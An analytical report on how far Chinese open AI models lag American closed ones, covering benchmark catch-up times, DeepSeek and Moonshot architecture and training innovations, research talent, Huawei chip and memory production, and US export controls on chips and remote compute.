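Cloutier and colleagues claim that each generation of open models has caught up with closed models in half the time the previous one needed. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). For each era they chose benchmarks that were demanding at the time, such as school mathematics for the first and software engineering for the third. They ran most of the tests themselves, scaled the scores so that the era's best result on each benchmark was 100, and took a simple average across benchmarks. They measure catch-up time from the release of the era's first leading closed model to the release of the first open model that beat it.

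| First closed model of the era | First open model to beat it | Catch-up time | Average time between frontier releases | Releases per catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

The 17 months are counted from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers, and the last column is calculated by division. Followers caught up faster in each successive era, but leaders also released models more often, so the last column suggests that the number of releases it took to catch up hardly changed. Newer releases may be smaller advances than older ones, though.

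The halving also depends heavily on which models the time is measured from. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Claude Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open models needed six months to pass it. If the third era is measured from GPT-5.2, the time fell by less than a third from the second era. In the first era, DeepSeek's V3 came within two points of GPT-4o about seven months after GPT-4o's release, faster than the second era's 8.5 months. Three eras are too few to show a trend when the choice of model changes the result this much.

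Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge some of the other weaknesses. Developers can train towards public benchmarks, and Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 beats it on their composite score. They also doubt that recent American models look easier to catch because longer safety testing delays their release, which is when the clock starts. The gap between the end of training and release was already 218 days for GPT-4.

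Averages across all models do not show the gap halving. *How far behind are open models?* found that it had grown since R1. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and later at four months for January to May 2026. The gap on its index also rose slightly, from seven points to eight.

Epoch AI's test is lenient. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. To allow for error, it randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Requiring the open model's central score to be higher would increase the estimated lag from four months to six. Epoch AI acknowledges that private tests and unreleased models could lengthen it further.

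Other choices of scale change the answer just as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and matched GLM-5.2 with a model only 3.4 months older, while CAISI's tests matched it with one six months older. Cloutier and colleagues have good evidence that followers now match the first model of a new kind sooner than they used to. The lag behind the newest model could still be steady, because the leaders keep improving their models after the first one.

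### Why copying leaves a lag

Even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would need time to use it. Epoch AI assumes a three-month training run, during which the leader keeps improving. Before that run, the follower usually has to do experiments to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying can't replace experiments.

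These delays set a minimum lag. If a follower needs one month to understand an advance, two to experiment and three to train a model, it will be six months behind each time, however skilled its researchers are. The lag does not have to grow with each advance, because the follower can start on the next one as soon as it appears. But it cannot fall to zero unless the follower makes some of the advances itself.

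Leading laboratories also copy from their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as Moonshot can, and researchers move in both directions between rich and poor laboratories. Shared improvements therefore leave the gap in compute unchanged, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI also cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. It admits that market value is a poor proxy for AI capability, but the estimate is no reason to expect that borrowed research could offset a tenfold difference in compute.

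The argument from training time is weaker for recent advances than for older ones. Three months is a fair allowance for training a new model from scratch, but Z.ai took only 59 days to get from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 because it reused the base model. Followers that already have a strong base model can now respond very quickly when an advance lies in post-training. Even so, at their combined average pace of one release every 51 days, OpenAI and Anthropic would have released another model before Z.ai finished.

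## Can Chinese researchers supply the ideas themselves?

Chinese researchers already supply many of the ideas in their own models. They have invented methods that make models much cheaper to train and run, and developers elsewhere have adopted some of these. They have started fewer new lines of research, and Google and OpenAI started most of the ones behind language models. People disagree about whether this is due to a lack of talent or a lack of compute. The answer matters if China is cut off from US research, because China trains plenty of researchers but could not quickly make up a shortage of chips.

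### Two inventions from DeepSeek

Two of DeepSeek's most influential methods date from 2024. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO reduces the memory needed during reinforcement learning.

The first method changes what a model stores when it uses attention. For every token, the model computes a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. Roughly, the key describes what kind of information the token carries, and the value holds the information itself. To produce the next token, the model compares the current position with all the earlier keys and blends the values whose keys match best. Every layer does this in many parallel "heads", each with its own keys and values. The computer stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them for each new token. In a long conversation this store, known as the KV cache, takes up much of the chip's memory.

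*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how multi-head latent attention shrinks the cache:

1. The model multiplies its internal representation of a token by a learned matrix, which gives a much shorter list of numbers, the latent vector.
2. It stores only this latent vector and one small extra key that records the token's position.
3. When it needs the token again, it multiplies the latent vector by two more learned matrices to produce the keys and values for all the heads.

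Training adjusts these matrices along with the rest of the network, so the model learns a compression that keeps the information it needs. DeepSeek reports performance comparable to that of standard attention.

The savings are large. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a cache of about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the cache would take up about 7, 33 and 52 gigabytes respectively. The models differ in more than their attention, so the method may not explain the whole difference. But V3 has the smallest cache despite having the most weights, and the other two models already use an earlier memory-saving method, in which several heads share one set of keys and values.

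GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, tackles a different cost. In reinforcement learning, a reward is informative only in comparison with what the model could have expected to score. The usual method, PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a second model to predict that expected score. The second model is typically about as large as the first, so it adds a heavy burden of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) drops it. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward, *r*, with the rest of the group:

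*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

*A* is called the advantage, and the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose the model gives four answers, and a checker scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes every token in the first and fourth answers more likely and every token in the other two less likely. The full method also limits how much a single update can change the model, and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference copy.

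If only one of the four answers is right, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The right answer now gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the model learns essentially nothing from the question. A developer using GRPO therefore needs many questions that the model gets right only some of the time, which is one reason good training tasks are valuable.

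GRPO also needs more answers to each question than PPO usually does, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because it evaluates each answer only by comparing it with the others in its group. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question when it introduced the method. The resulting model, with seven billion weights, scored 51.7% on a benchmark of competition mathematics, higher than any other open model with up to 70 billion. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train R1 and was still using it for V4.

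### New designs in 2026

Multi-head latent attention makes each entry in the cache smaller. For V4, DeepSeek also reduced the number of entries. *DeepSeek-V4* describes layers that merge the entries for several neighbouring tokens into one, using learned weights. A small scoring component then compares the current token with all the merged entries, and the model applies full attention only to the best matches. The model also keeps uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens, since these tend to be the most relevant. These layers alternate with others that merge far more tokens at a time but attend to every merged entry.

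DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of one million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per new token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache memory. These savings matter most for agents, which accumulate very long records as they work.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have also both revised the residual connection, ResNet's central technique, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains Moonshot's concern that every layer's output enters the total with the same weight, so the total grows with depth and each layer's share shrinks. If all the outputs were the same size, a layer's share would be a tenth after ten layers and a hundredth after a hundred. Moonshot's method, Attention Residuals, replaces the plain sum with a weighted one. For each token, the network computes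 a weight for each earlier layer's output. To save memory, Moonshot groups the layers into blocks and weights the blocks instead.

DeepSeek replaced the single running total with several parallel ones, which the network mixes at each layer. An earlier version of this idea often made training unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. If each of 60 layers amplified the signal by 10%, for example, it would end up about 300 times as strong. DeepSeek prevents this by allowing no negative mixing weights and making every row and column of weights add up to one. If two running totals are 10 and 20, and each keeps 0.7 of its own value and takes 0.3 of the other's, they become 13 and 17, which still add up to 30.

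According to Moonshot's announcement (Kimi, 2026), Kimi K3 combines Attention Residuals with a second new method, Kimi Delta Attention. Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size memory in most of the network's layers. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes it as a finer-grained version of an existing method, Gated DeltaNet. It fades different parts of the memory at different rates, rather than the whole memory at one rate as Gated DeltaNet does, so the model can keep some information for longer.

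It is harder to say how much these designs improve a model. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's claim that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. The company's figure also includes better data and other changes. Adoption by others is some independent evidence that the ideas work. By November 2026, another developer had built Attention Residuals into a base model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a simple implementation would have tripled the memory needed for saved intermediate results, so the developer recomputed some of them instead.

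### Does America set the direction?

Most of these inventions let a developer do the same thing with less memory or computation. AI Under Heaven reports that Tang Jie of Z.ai argues more broadly that Chinese breakthroughs have optimised AI models without developing their underlying principles.

The history of language models gives him some support. Epoch AI gives three examples of notable innovations from companies rich in compute. The first is the Transformer, a network design that uses attention to process a whole passage in parallel. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and DeepSeek V4 still uses it. The second is the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, which describe how a model's errors fall predictably as its size, training data and compute grow. They gave companies a reason to pay for much larger training runs. The third is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which began another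 line of research.

Chinese research has also contributed to the field's direction, not just its efficiency. The Transformer, the most important American design of the period, relies on residual connections, a technique developed in Beijing. More recently, a team from ByteDance and a Beijing university won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2024 for a method that generates images by starting with a coarse version and predicting successively finer ones. This was a new approach to the task, rather than just a more efficient version of an existing one.

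American researchers have done plenty of efficiency work too. In 2019 Noam Shazeer, then at Google, proposed that all the attention heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, which addresses the same memory problem as DeepSeek's latent attention. The two kinds of advance also overlap. Epoch AI treats the Transformer as an efficiency gain whose benefit grows with training compute. GRPO began as a way to save memory, but removing the second model also made reinforcement learning affordable for more laboratories.

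Three breakthroughs are also a small sample, and two of them came before Moonshot and most of today's other Chinese competitors existed. Only the third, reasoning, came when Chinese companies were seriously building large language models. OpenAI got there first, which is some evidence of an American advantage, but a single result can't show how large that advantage is.

The trend favours China. DigiChina's *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* (2019) reported that deep-learning researchers named ResNet as one significant contribution from a Chinese laboratory, but most struggled to think of a second. Anyone who has read the DeepSeek and Moonshot papers could easily name another now. Still, no Chinese company has yet produced work that changed the course of language models as much as the Transformer or o1 did. If cut off from US research, Chinese laboratories could keep making their models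 cheaper and better, but there is less evidence that they would find the next advance as important as reasoning models as soon as OpenAI or Google would.

### Where the researchers are

China's universities train a large share of the world's AI researchers, and many of them work in the United States. According to Qian, researchers from China made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. In Sheehan and Zhuang's 2019 sample, the share with Chinese first degrees was 27%. The two figures come from different counts, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of change.

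Sheehan and Zhuang also found that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers stayed in the United States. That is a loss of a little over 2% a year, too small to call a mass return. Qian cites the finding and concludes that talent still flows one way, from China to the United States.

The finding doesn't fully support that conclusion. It covers only people who had moved to America by 2019 and published at a leading conference. Someone who graduated from Tsinghua in 2023 and went straight to DeepSeek would not be counted. In 2019, DigiChina reported an estimate that nearly three-quarters of the AI researchers trained in China ended up abroad. If that proportion has since fallen, China could have gained thousands of researchers even if none returned from America.

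The Stanford Review's *We Trained China’s AI Researchers*, an opinion article by Stanford students, argues that Chinese universities produce engineers as good as those from Stanford and MIT. At ICLR, a leading AI conference, American papers outnumbered Chinese ones five to one in 2021, but the numbers were almost equal by 2025. The students also interviewed researchers, including one at a leading American laboratory, who said that much of the exciting new work on training models from human feedback now came from China.

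Papers at conferences such as ICLR are a reasonable measure of how many capable researchers a country has, but a poor measure of who leads, because the leading American companies now keep much of their best work secret while DeepSeek and Moonshot publish theirs. The interviews also come from only a few anonymous people, and the article they appear in was written to warn Americans. Even so, the change in the numbers is too big to dismiss, and Chinese laboratories no longer depend on a small group of people trained abroad.

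Even a few returnees can matter, since one person can bring home unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed. Besides Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Qian mentions Yao Shunyu, who returned from the United States and is now Tencent's chief AI scientist. A cut-off could stop Chinese companies from learning about new American work through such people, but it could also send more Chinese researchers home. The Stanford students make a related complaint about American visa rules, which require Chinese doctoral students to arrive intending to leave after graduation.

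American companies compete for these people with higher pay, though estimates of the gap vary widely. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It says the American salaries are roughly double even after adjusting for purchasing power, but it appears to have converted DeepSeek's salaries at the ordinary exchange rate of about seven yuan to the dollar. Adjusting for China's lower prices would narrow the gap. Qian reports a larger gap, with Chinese pay at about an eighth of American pay. The two estimates may cover different groups, since Epoch AI compares junior staff and American companies pay their most sought-after researchers far more.

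Chinese laboratories also employ far fewer people. Qian reports that DeepSeek had one-twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. The gap in research talent may be smaller, because a company with many business customers also needs sales, legal and support staff. Still, the difference in headcount suggests that DeepSeek could hire many more researchers if it had the money and the chips to keep them busy. Qian thinks the chip shortage itself makes hiring harder, because it leaves researchers in China less freedom to try new ideas.

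### Can a laboratory short of compute out-invent a rich one?

The Stanford students see talent as the key to innovation and expect China's growing supply of it to erode the American lead. Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts that talent is enough. He accepts that Chinese researchers are brilliant and cites latent attention and GRPO as signs of excellent judgement. But he argues that companies with little compute are unlikely to invent faster than companies with ten times as much, mainly because testing ideas takes compute.

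Suppose, for illustration, that one promising idea in 20 works and that each test takes the same amount of compute. A laboratory with enough compute to run 100 tests a year will find about five improvements in that time. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute will find about one every two years. To keep up, it would have to choose ideas well enough for half its tests to succeed. At present it can also copy some of the larger laboratory's successes, but it would lose most of those if it were cut off from US research.

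The cost of these tests is easy to overlook. The widely quoted cost of training DeepSeek's V3, $5.576 million, covers only the official training run on 2,048 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure excludes the earlier research and the experiments on designs and data. Ho adds that compute affects which inventions are worth having. Some methods, such as the Transformer, save proportionally more in larger training runs, so they help rich companies most.

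Ho gives several decent arguments on the other side. A laboratory short of compute has a strong reason to look for radical savings, while one with plenty of compute may avoid risky methods because a failed run would be so expensive. He also acknowledges that some great inventions may not have needed much compute. GRPO supports this point, since DeepSeek first demonstrated it on a model about a hundredth the size of V3. Ho replies that the biggest discoveries nonetheless came from companies rich in compute.

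That reply is weaker than it looks. Google and OpenAI had more compute than their rivals, but also more money, an early start and many of the best researchers, so we can't tell from their record which of these advantages produced the discoveries. The argument about testing is stronger because it doesn't rely on history. It holds as long as researchers can't tell in advance, or from small trials, which ideas will work at full scale.

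Comparing one laboratory with another may also be misleading for a whole country, because Chinese laboratories can divide the search among themselves if they share what they find. In the example above, ten poor laboratories that tried different ideas and published the results would together make as many discoveries as the rich one. Chinese laboratories already share a good deal. DeepSeek trained most of V4 with Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights, following a version that Moonshot had adapted for large models. A graduate of a leading Chinese university told the Stanford students that universities and companies there share research and computing infrastructure closely.

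However, the improvements that Chinese laboratories publish also help American companies. K3's claimed 2.5-fold gain in efficiency would reduce a tenfold disadvantage in compute to a fourfold one, but only until richer companies adopted the same methods. Chinese laboratories could keep their discoveries secret instead, but each would then have to repeat more of the others' experiments.

Zhao and colleagues list Alibaba and ByteDance alongside Google, Meta and xAI as owners of clusters with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Ho's tenfold gap is between Anthropic and two of the smaller Chinese companies, so it probably overstates the disadvantage of the largest ones.

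Ho is probably right that China would make fewer discoveries than the United States while it has much less compute for experiments. But a Chinese laboratory does not need to make discoveries faster than OpenAI to reach OpenAI's present level later. Ho's argument could become stronger because, as he notes, companies with more compute can run more copies of their best models to help with research. In April 2026 he considered this effect noticeable but modest, and expected it to grow within a few years.

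### The American software underneath

Chinese inventions still depend on much American software. Most researchers build models with a framework, a library of ready-made components, so they don't have to program all the mathematics themselves. PyTorch, one of the leading frameworks, originally came from Facebook. It relies on small programs called kernels, which carry out individual calculations on a chip. Developers usually write kernels for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

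This dependence worried Chinese experts long before the current export controls. In 2019 the technology news account DeepTech described American frameworks as "traps" that could "suffocate" Chinese AI, according to DigiChina. China already had alternatives, but few people used them. Baidu's PaddlePaddle trailed PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow by a factor of three to ten on various measures of activity on GitHub, where programmers share code. Huawei had launched its MindSpore framework only that August. Even a good new framework is at a disadvantage, because researchers prefer the one their collaborators use, and frameworks with more users are generally better maintained.

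By 2026 DeepSeek had reduced its dependence but not ended it. V4's design would have required hundreds of separate PyTorch operations. DeepSeek replaced most of them with its own combined kernels, written in TileLang, a specialised programming language. It also devised a way to overlap calculation with communication between chips, and tested it on Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. The overlap sped up ordinary use of the model by 50% to 73% over strong alternatives. But the version of this method that *DeepSeek-V4* announces for public release is written for CUDA, so outside developers get the most direct benefit on Nvidia hardware.

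In a cut-off, losing access to PyTorch would be a smaller problem than losing access to CUDA. PyTorch's code is open, so Chinese companies could keep using the copies they have and maintain their own version, though they would miss later improvements. CUDA is harder to replace because it is tied to Nvidia's chips. A company that switched to Huawei's Ascend chips would have to rewrite and retune its kernels. DeepSeek's tests on Ascend show that a strong engineering team can do this for at least one demanding part of a model. For a smaller company, the same work could take much of the time its engineers would otherwise spend on new ideas.

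## How much computing power could China field without American chips?

Without American chips, China could still fill large data centres and probably train strong models, but it would have only a small fraction of the compute that American companies have. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute in 2026 as America's Nvidia. Many of Huawei's chips also contain foreign memory. China has more compute than Huawei's output suggests because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. In November 2026 the US government moved to stop most of the renting.

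### What developers need compute for

A developer needs compute to test ideas, train the finished model and run it for customers. A national shortage does the least harm to the final training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI chips to production lines. A manufacturer with only a few lines can still build a flagship product by giving it priority, but it makes fewer units and has less room to try new designs. A Chinese laboratory can likewise concentrate its chips on one big training run, but this leaves fewer for experiments and for serving customers.

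Serving customers already takes up most of the chips. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that daily demand took up "the vast majority of our compute" (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). The demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* similarly estimates that China would need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for its AI work, of which only 128,000 would be for training and research. An H100-equivalent is the calculating speed of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

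A government could get more out of a small stock of chips by pooling them. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, imagines China gathering two-thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world's compute, into one national project. The leading American company would have 15% to 20%, at most twice as much, even though the US as a whole would have five times China's compute. But in late 2026 China's chips are still spread among Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and several start-ups, and pooling them would leave less for those companies' customers.

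### Why the ratios differ so much

Estimates of the American advantage range from fivefold to more than a hundredfold, mainly because they measure different things. The lowest estimates include all the AI chips in each country at a given time. AI Futures Project gave the United States about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. RAND's figures for total compute were 77% and 12%. China's share is smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies owned.

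The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds that the US has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. This ratio may be higher than the ratio for all chips because Chinese companies use so much of their compute to serve customers.

The highest ratios come from counting a year's production. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, Feith cites IFP's estimates for 2026, which are the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. The American figure is 43 to 111 times Huawei's, a range that includes the "about 50 times" in 80,000 Hours. It counts chips designed by American companies, although the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones.

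| Estimate | American advantage | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2024 | 5 times | All advanced AI chips |
| RAND, 2025 | about 6 times | All AI compute |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | over 10 times | Anthropic's compute spending and that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined |
| IFP, 2026, in ServerNews | about 16 times | Compute for training |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | about 26 times | A year's output of Nvidia and Huawei |
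| IFP, 2026, in Feith | 43 to 111 times | A year's output of American companies and Huawei |

China has a larger share of the chips in use than of chip production because many of the chips it uses are American. If China lost access to American chips, its share of production would matter more every year, as the American chips already in the country wore out or became outdated and Chinese companies could replace them only with Chinese ones.

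### What Chinese factories can make

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses an older generation of machines and exposes the same layer several times to draw finer lines. This is slower and costlier, and each extra step can go wrong. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's twofold advantage to last until at least 2030.

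Even SMIC's chips depend on foreign equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Despite US sanctions, China has enough AI processors* described in 2024 how SMIC got round the limits on sales to its advanced factory. SMIC used a bridge to move wafers between that factory and an older one that could still import advanced tools. Huawei also obtained about three million pieces of processor silicon from TSMC through a Chinese proxy company, according to RAND. China alone could therefore have made fewer chips than its record so far suggests.

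Huawei can partly make up for coarser circuits by putting more silicon into each chip. But a larger die (a single piece of silicon) is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a process that produces 70% good dies at 137 square millimetres, the size of a phone chip, produces only 12% at 800. At the same defect rate, about 18% would be good at 665 square millimetres, the size Huawei used in its best chip of 2025, and about 35% at 400. This is probably why Huawei chose dies of about 400 square millimetres for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, which calculates about half as fast as an H100.

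Memory limits China's production of AI chips even more than processor manufacturing does. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, three times what Huawei would need to make millions of processor dies a month. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, can't supply nearly enough HBM for that many dies. It has begun making HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

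US rules have banned HBM sales to China since December 2024. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 chip output from the memory available for each kind of chip. The last column below is calculated from the speed of each chip.

| Huawei chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
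| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

The slower memory in half of Huawei's AI chips is probably Chinese, so together with the 240,000 chips that have Chinese HBM, Huawei could have made about a million chips this year without any foreign memory. These would provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or around 2% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. The widely repeated figure that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory counts only the chips with Chinese HBM. By that count, Nvidia's total would be nearly 200 times Huawei's.

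CXMT is expanding quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to about nine, because its processors are improving faster. Multiplying the two gives an advantage in total compute of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei would be making about a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM in 2028.

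Huawei could produce far more by 2030. Epoch AI calculates that it could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. That is roughly half to three-quarters of what Nvidia makes now, and Nvidia would already make about seven times that amount in 2028. The forecast suggests that China could eventually reach today's American level of computing power but would still be far behind the United States.

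These figures leave out China's smaller chip designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest these companies have supplied a little over a fifth of the compute from Chinese chips. They compete with Huawei for Chinese memory, so their output can't simply be added to Huawei's forecast.

### American chips in Chinese hands

The supply-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million:

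- 1,026,000 rented in data centres abroad
- 904,000 from Chinese chips
- 460,000 from foreign chips bought legally
- 452,000 from smuggled chips

About two-thirds was therefore foreign. A Chinese government speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals roughly 0.8 or 1.6 million H100s, depending on the number format used. The higher figure is close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without the rented chips.

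Nvidia kept legal sales to China going by designing chips to fit each new rule. When Washington banned the A100 in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. After a second round of rules a year later, it sold the H20 until April 2025. China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, but they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the measure ignores memory. The H20 has so much fast memory that it may be better than the H100 at serving users, so China's total in H100-equivalents may understate how many users it can serve.

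In January 2026 the US government approved sales of the H200, a stronger chip, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it to protect domestic chipmakers. 80,000 Hours reports that the companies instead bought more than a million graphics cards made for gaming and design, which fall just below the US export limits.

Estimates of smuggling are very rough. ChinaTalk's simulation-based estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news broke of an alleged plot by executives at Supermicro, an American server maker, to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well Chinese engineers can keep large clusters of them running. Enforcement can also work. After Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

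Renting grew out of a gap in the rules. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether that covered a data centre selling computing time to a Chinese customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips. ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet to the 300 servers they had rented could have taken months.

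IFP forecasts that China's compute will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with about 65% of it on American-designed chips. The remaining 35%, or about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, is the best available estimate of what China could field by then without American chips, although it probably includes many Huawei chips with Taiwanese processors or South Korean memory.

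### The tightening of November 2026

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule limiting how much computing power Chinese companies can rent, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of compute. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the limit at roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Suppliers now also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of smuggling.

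Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The department will decide case by case and has published no criteria. The department also claims that its 2023 rule already banned such renting, which surprised many in the business. The new rule, as written, does not cover data centres in the United States, and ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce it firmly. China's Ministry of Commerce called the new rule an abuse of export controls.

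If the rule worked perfectly and nothing replaced the lost chips, it would remove 2.8 million H100-equivalents from IFP's forecast for the end of 2027. The remaining six million would still be more than China had in October 2026, and Chinese chips would supply about half of that total. But the loss would fall mainly on the most useful chips. ChinaTalk estimates that renting supplied about a fifth of all Chinese compute in November, but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips are newer and sit in larger clusters.

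Some Chinese companies soon warned of delays. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* attributes this to a lack of chips. But in the underlying Reuters report, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a source said that American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay so far, and that the new rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a few days, so it can explain little of the original delay.

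Moonshot, which prefers to rent computing power abroad, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses that access completely. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might then not appear until the middle of 2027. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are less exposed because they are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, but Tencent's president still said that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Start-ups are already looking for chips in Europe, and a consultant in China suggested that middlemen might find them in Japan or Kazakhstan. How far China falls behind also depends on what its developers can still learn from American models.

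### Can Chinese chips train a frontier model?

Chinese chips already run popular models, but training is much harder. A company serving a model to customers can run many copies, each on a few chips, so a fault in one copy affects only some users. In a training run, thousands of chips adjust the same weights and exchange results at every step, so one broken chip or slow connection can hold up the rest. A training run on Huawei's chips would also have to coordinate more of them. RAND estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips would take about 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.

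Announcements often blur this distinction. In August 2025 Z.ai said its GLM models were compatible with Huawei's chips. Verdict's *Z.ai enhances AI models for Huawei chips* reports that the company planned to use the chips for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further and takes far less compute than training one from scratch.

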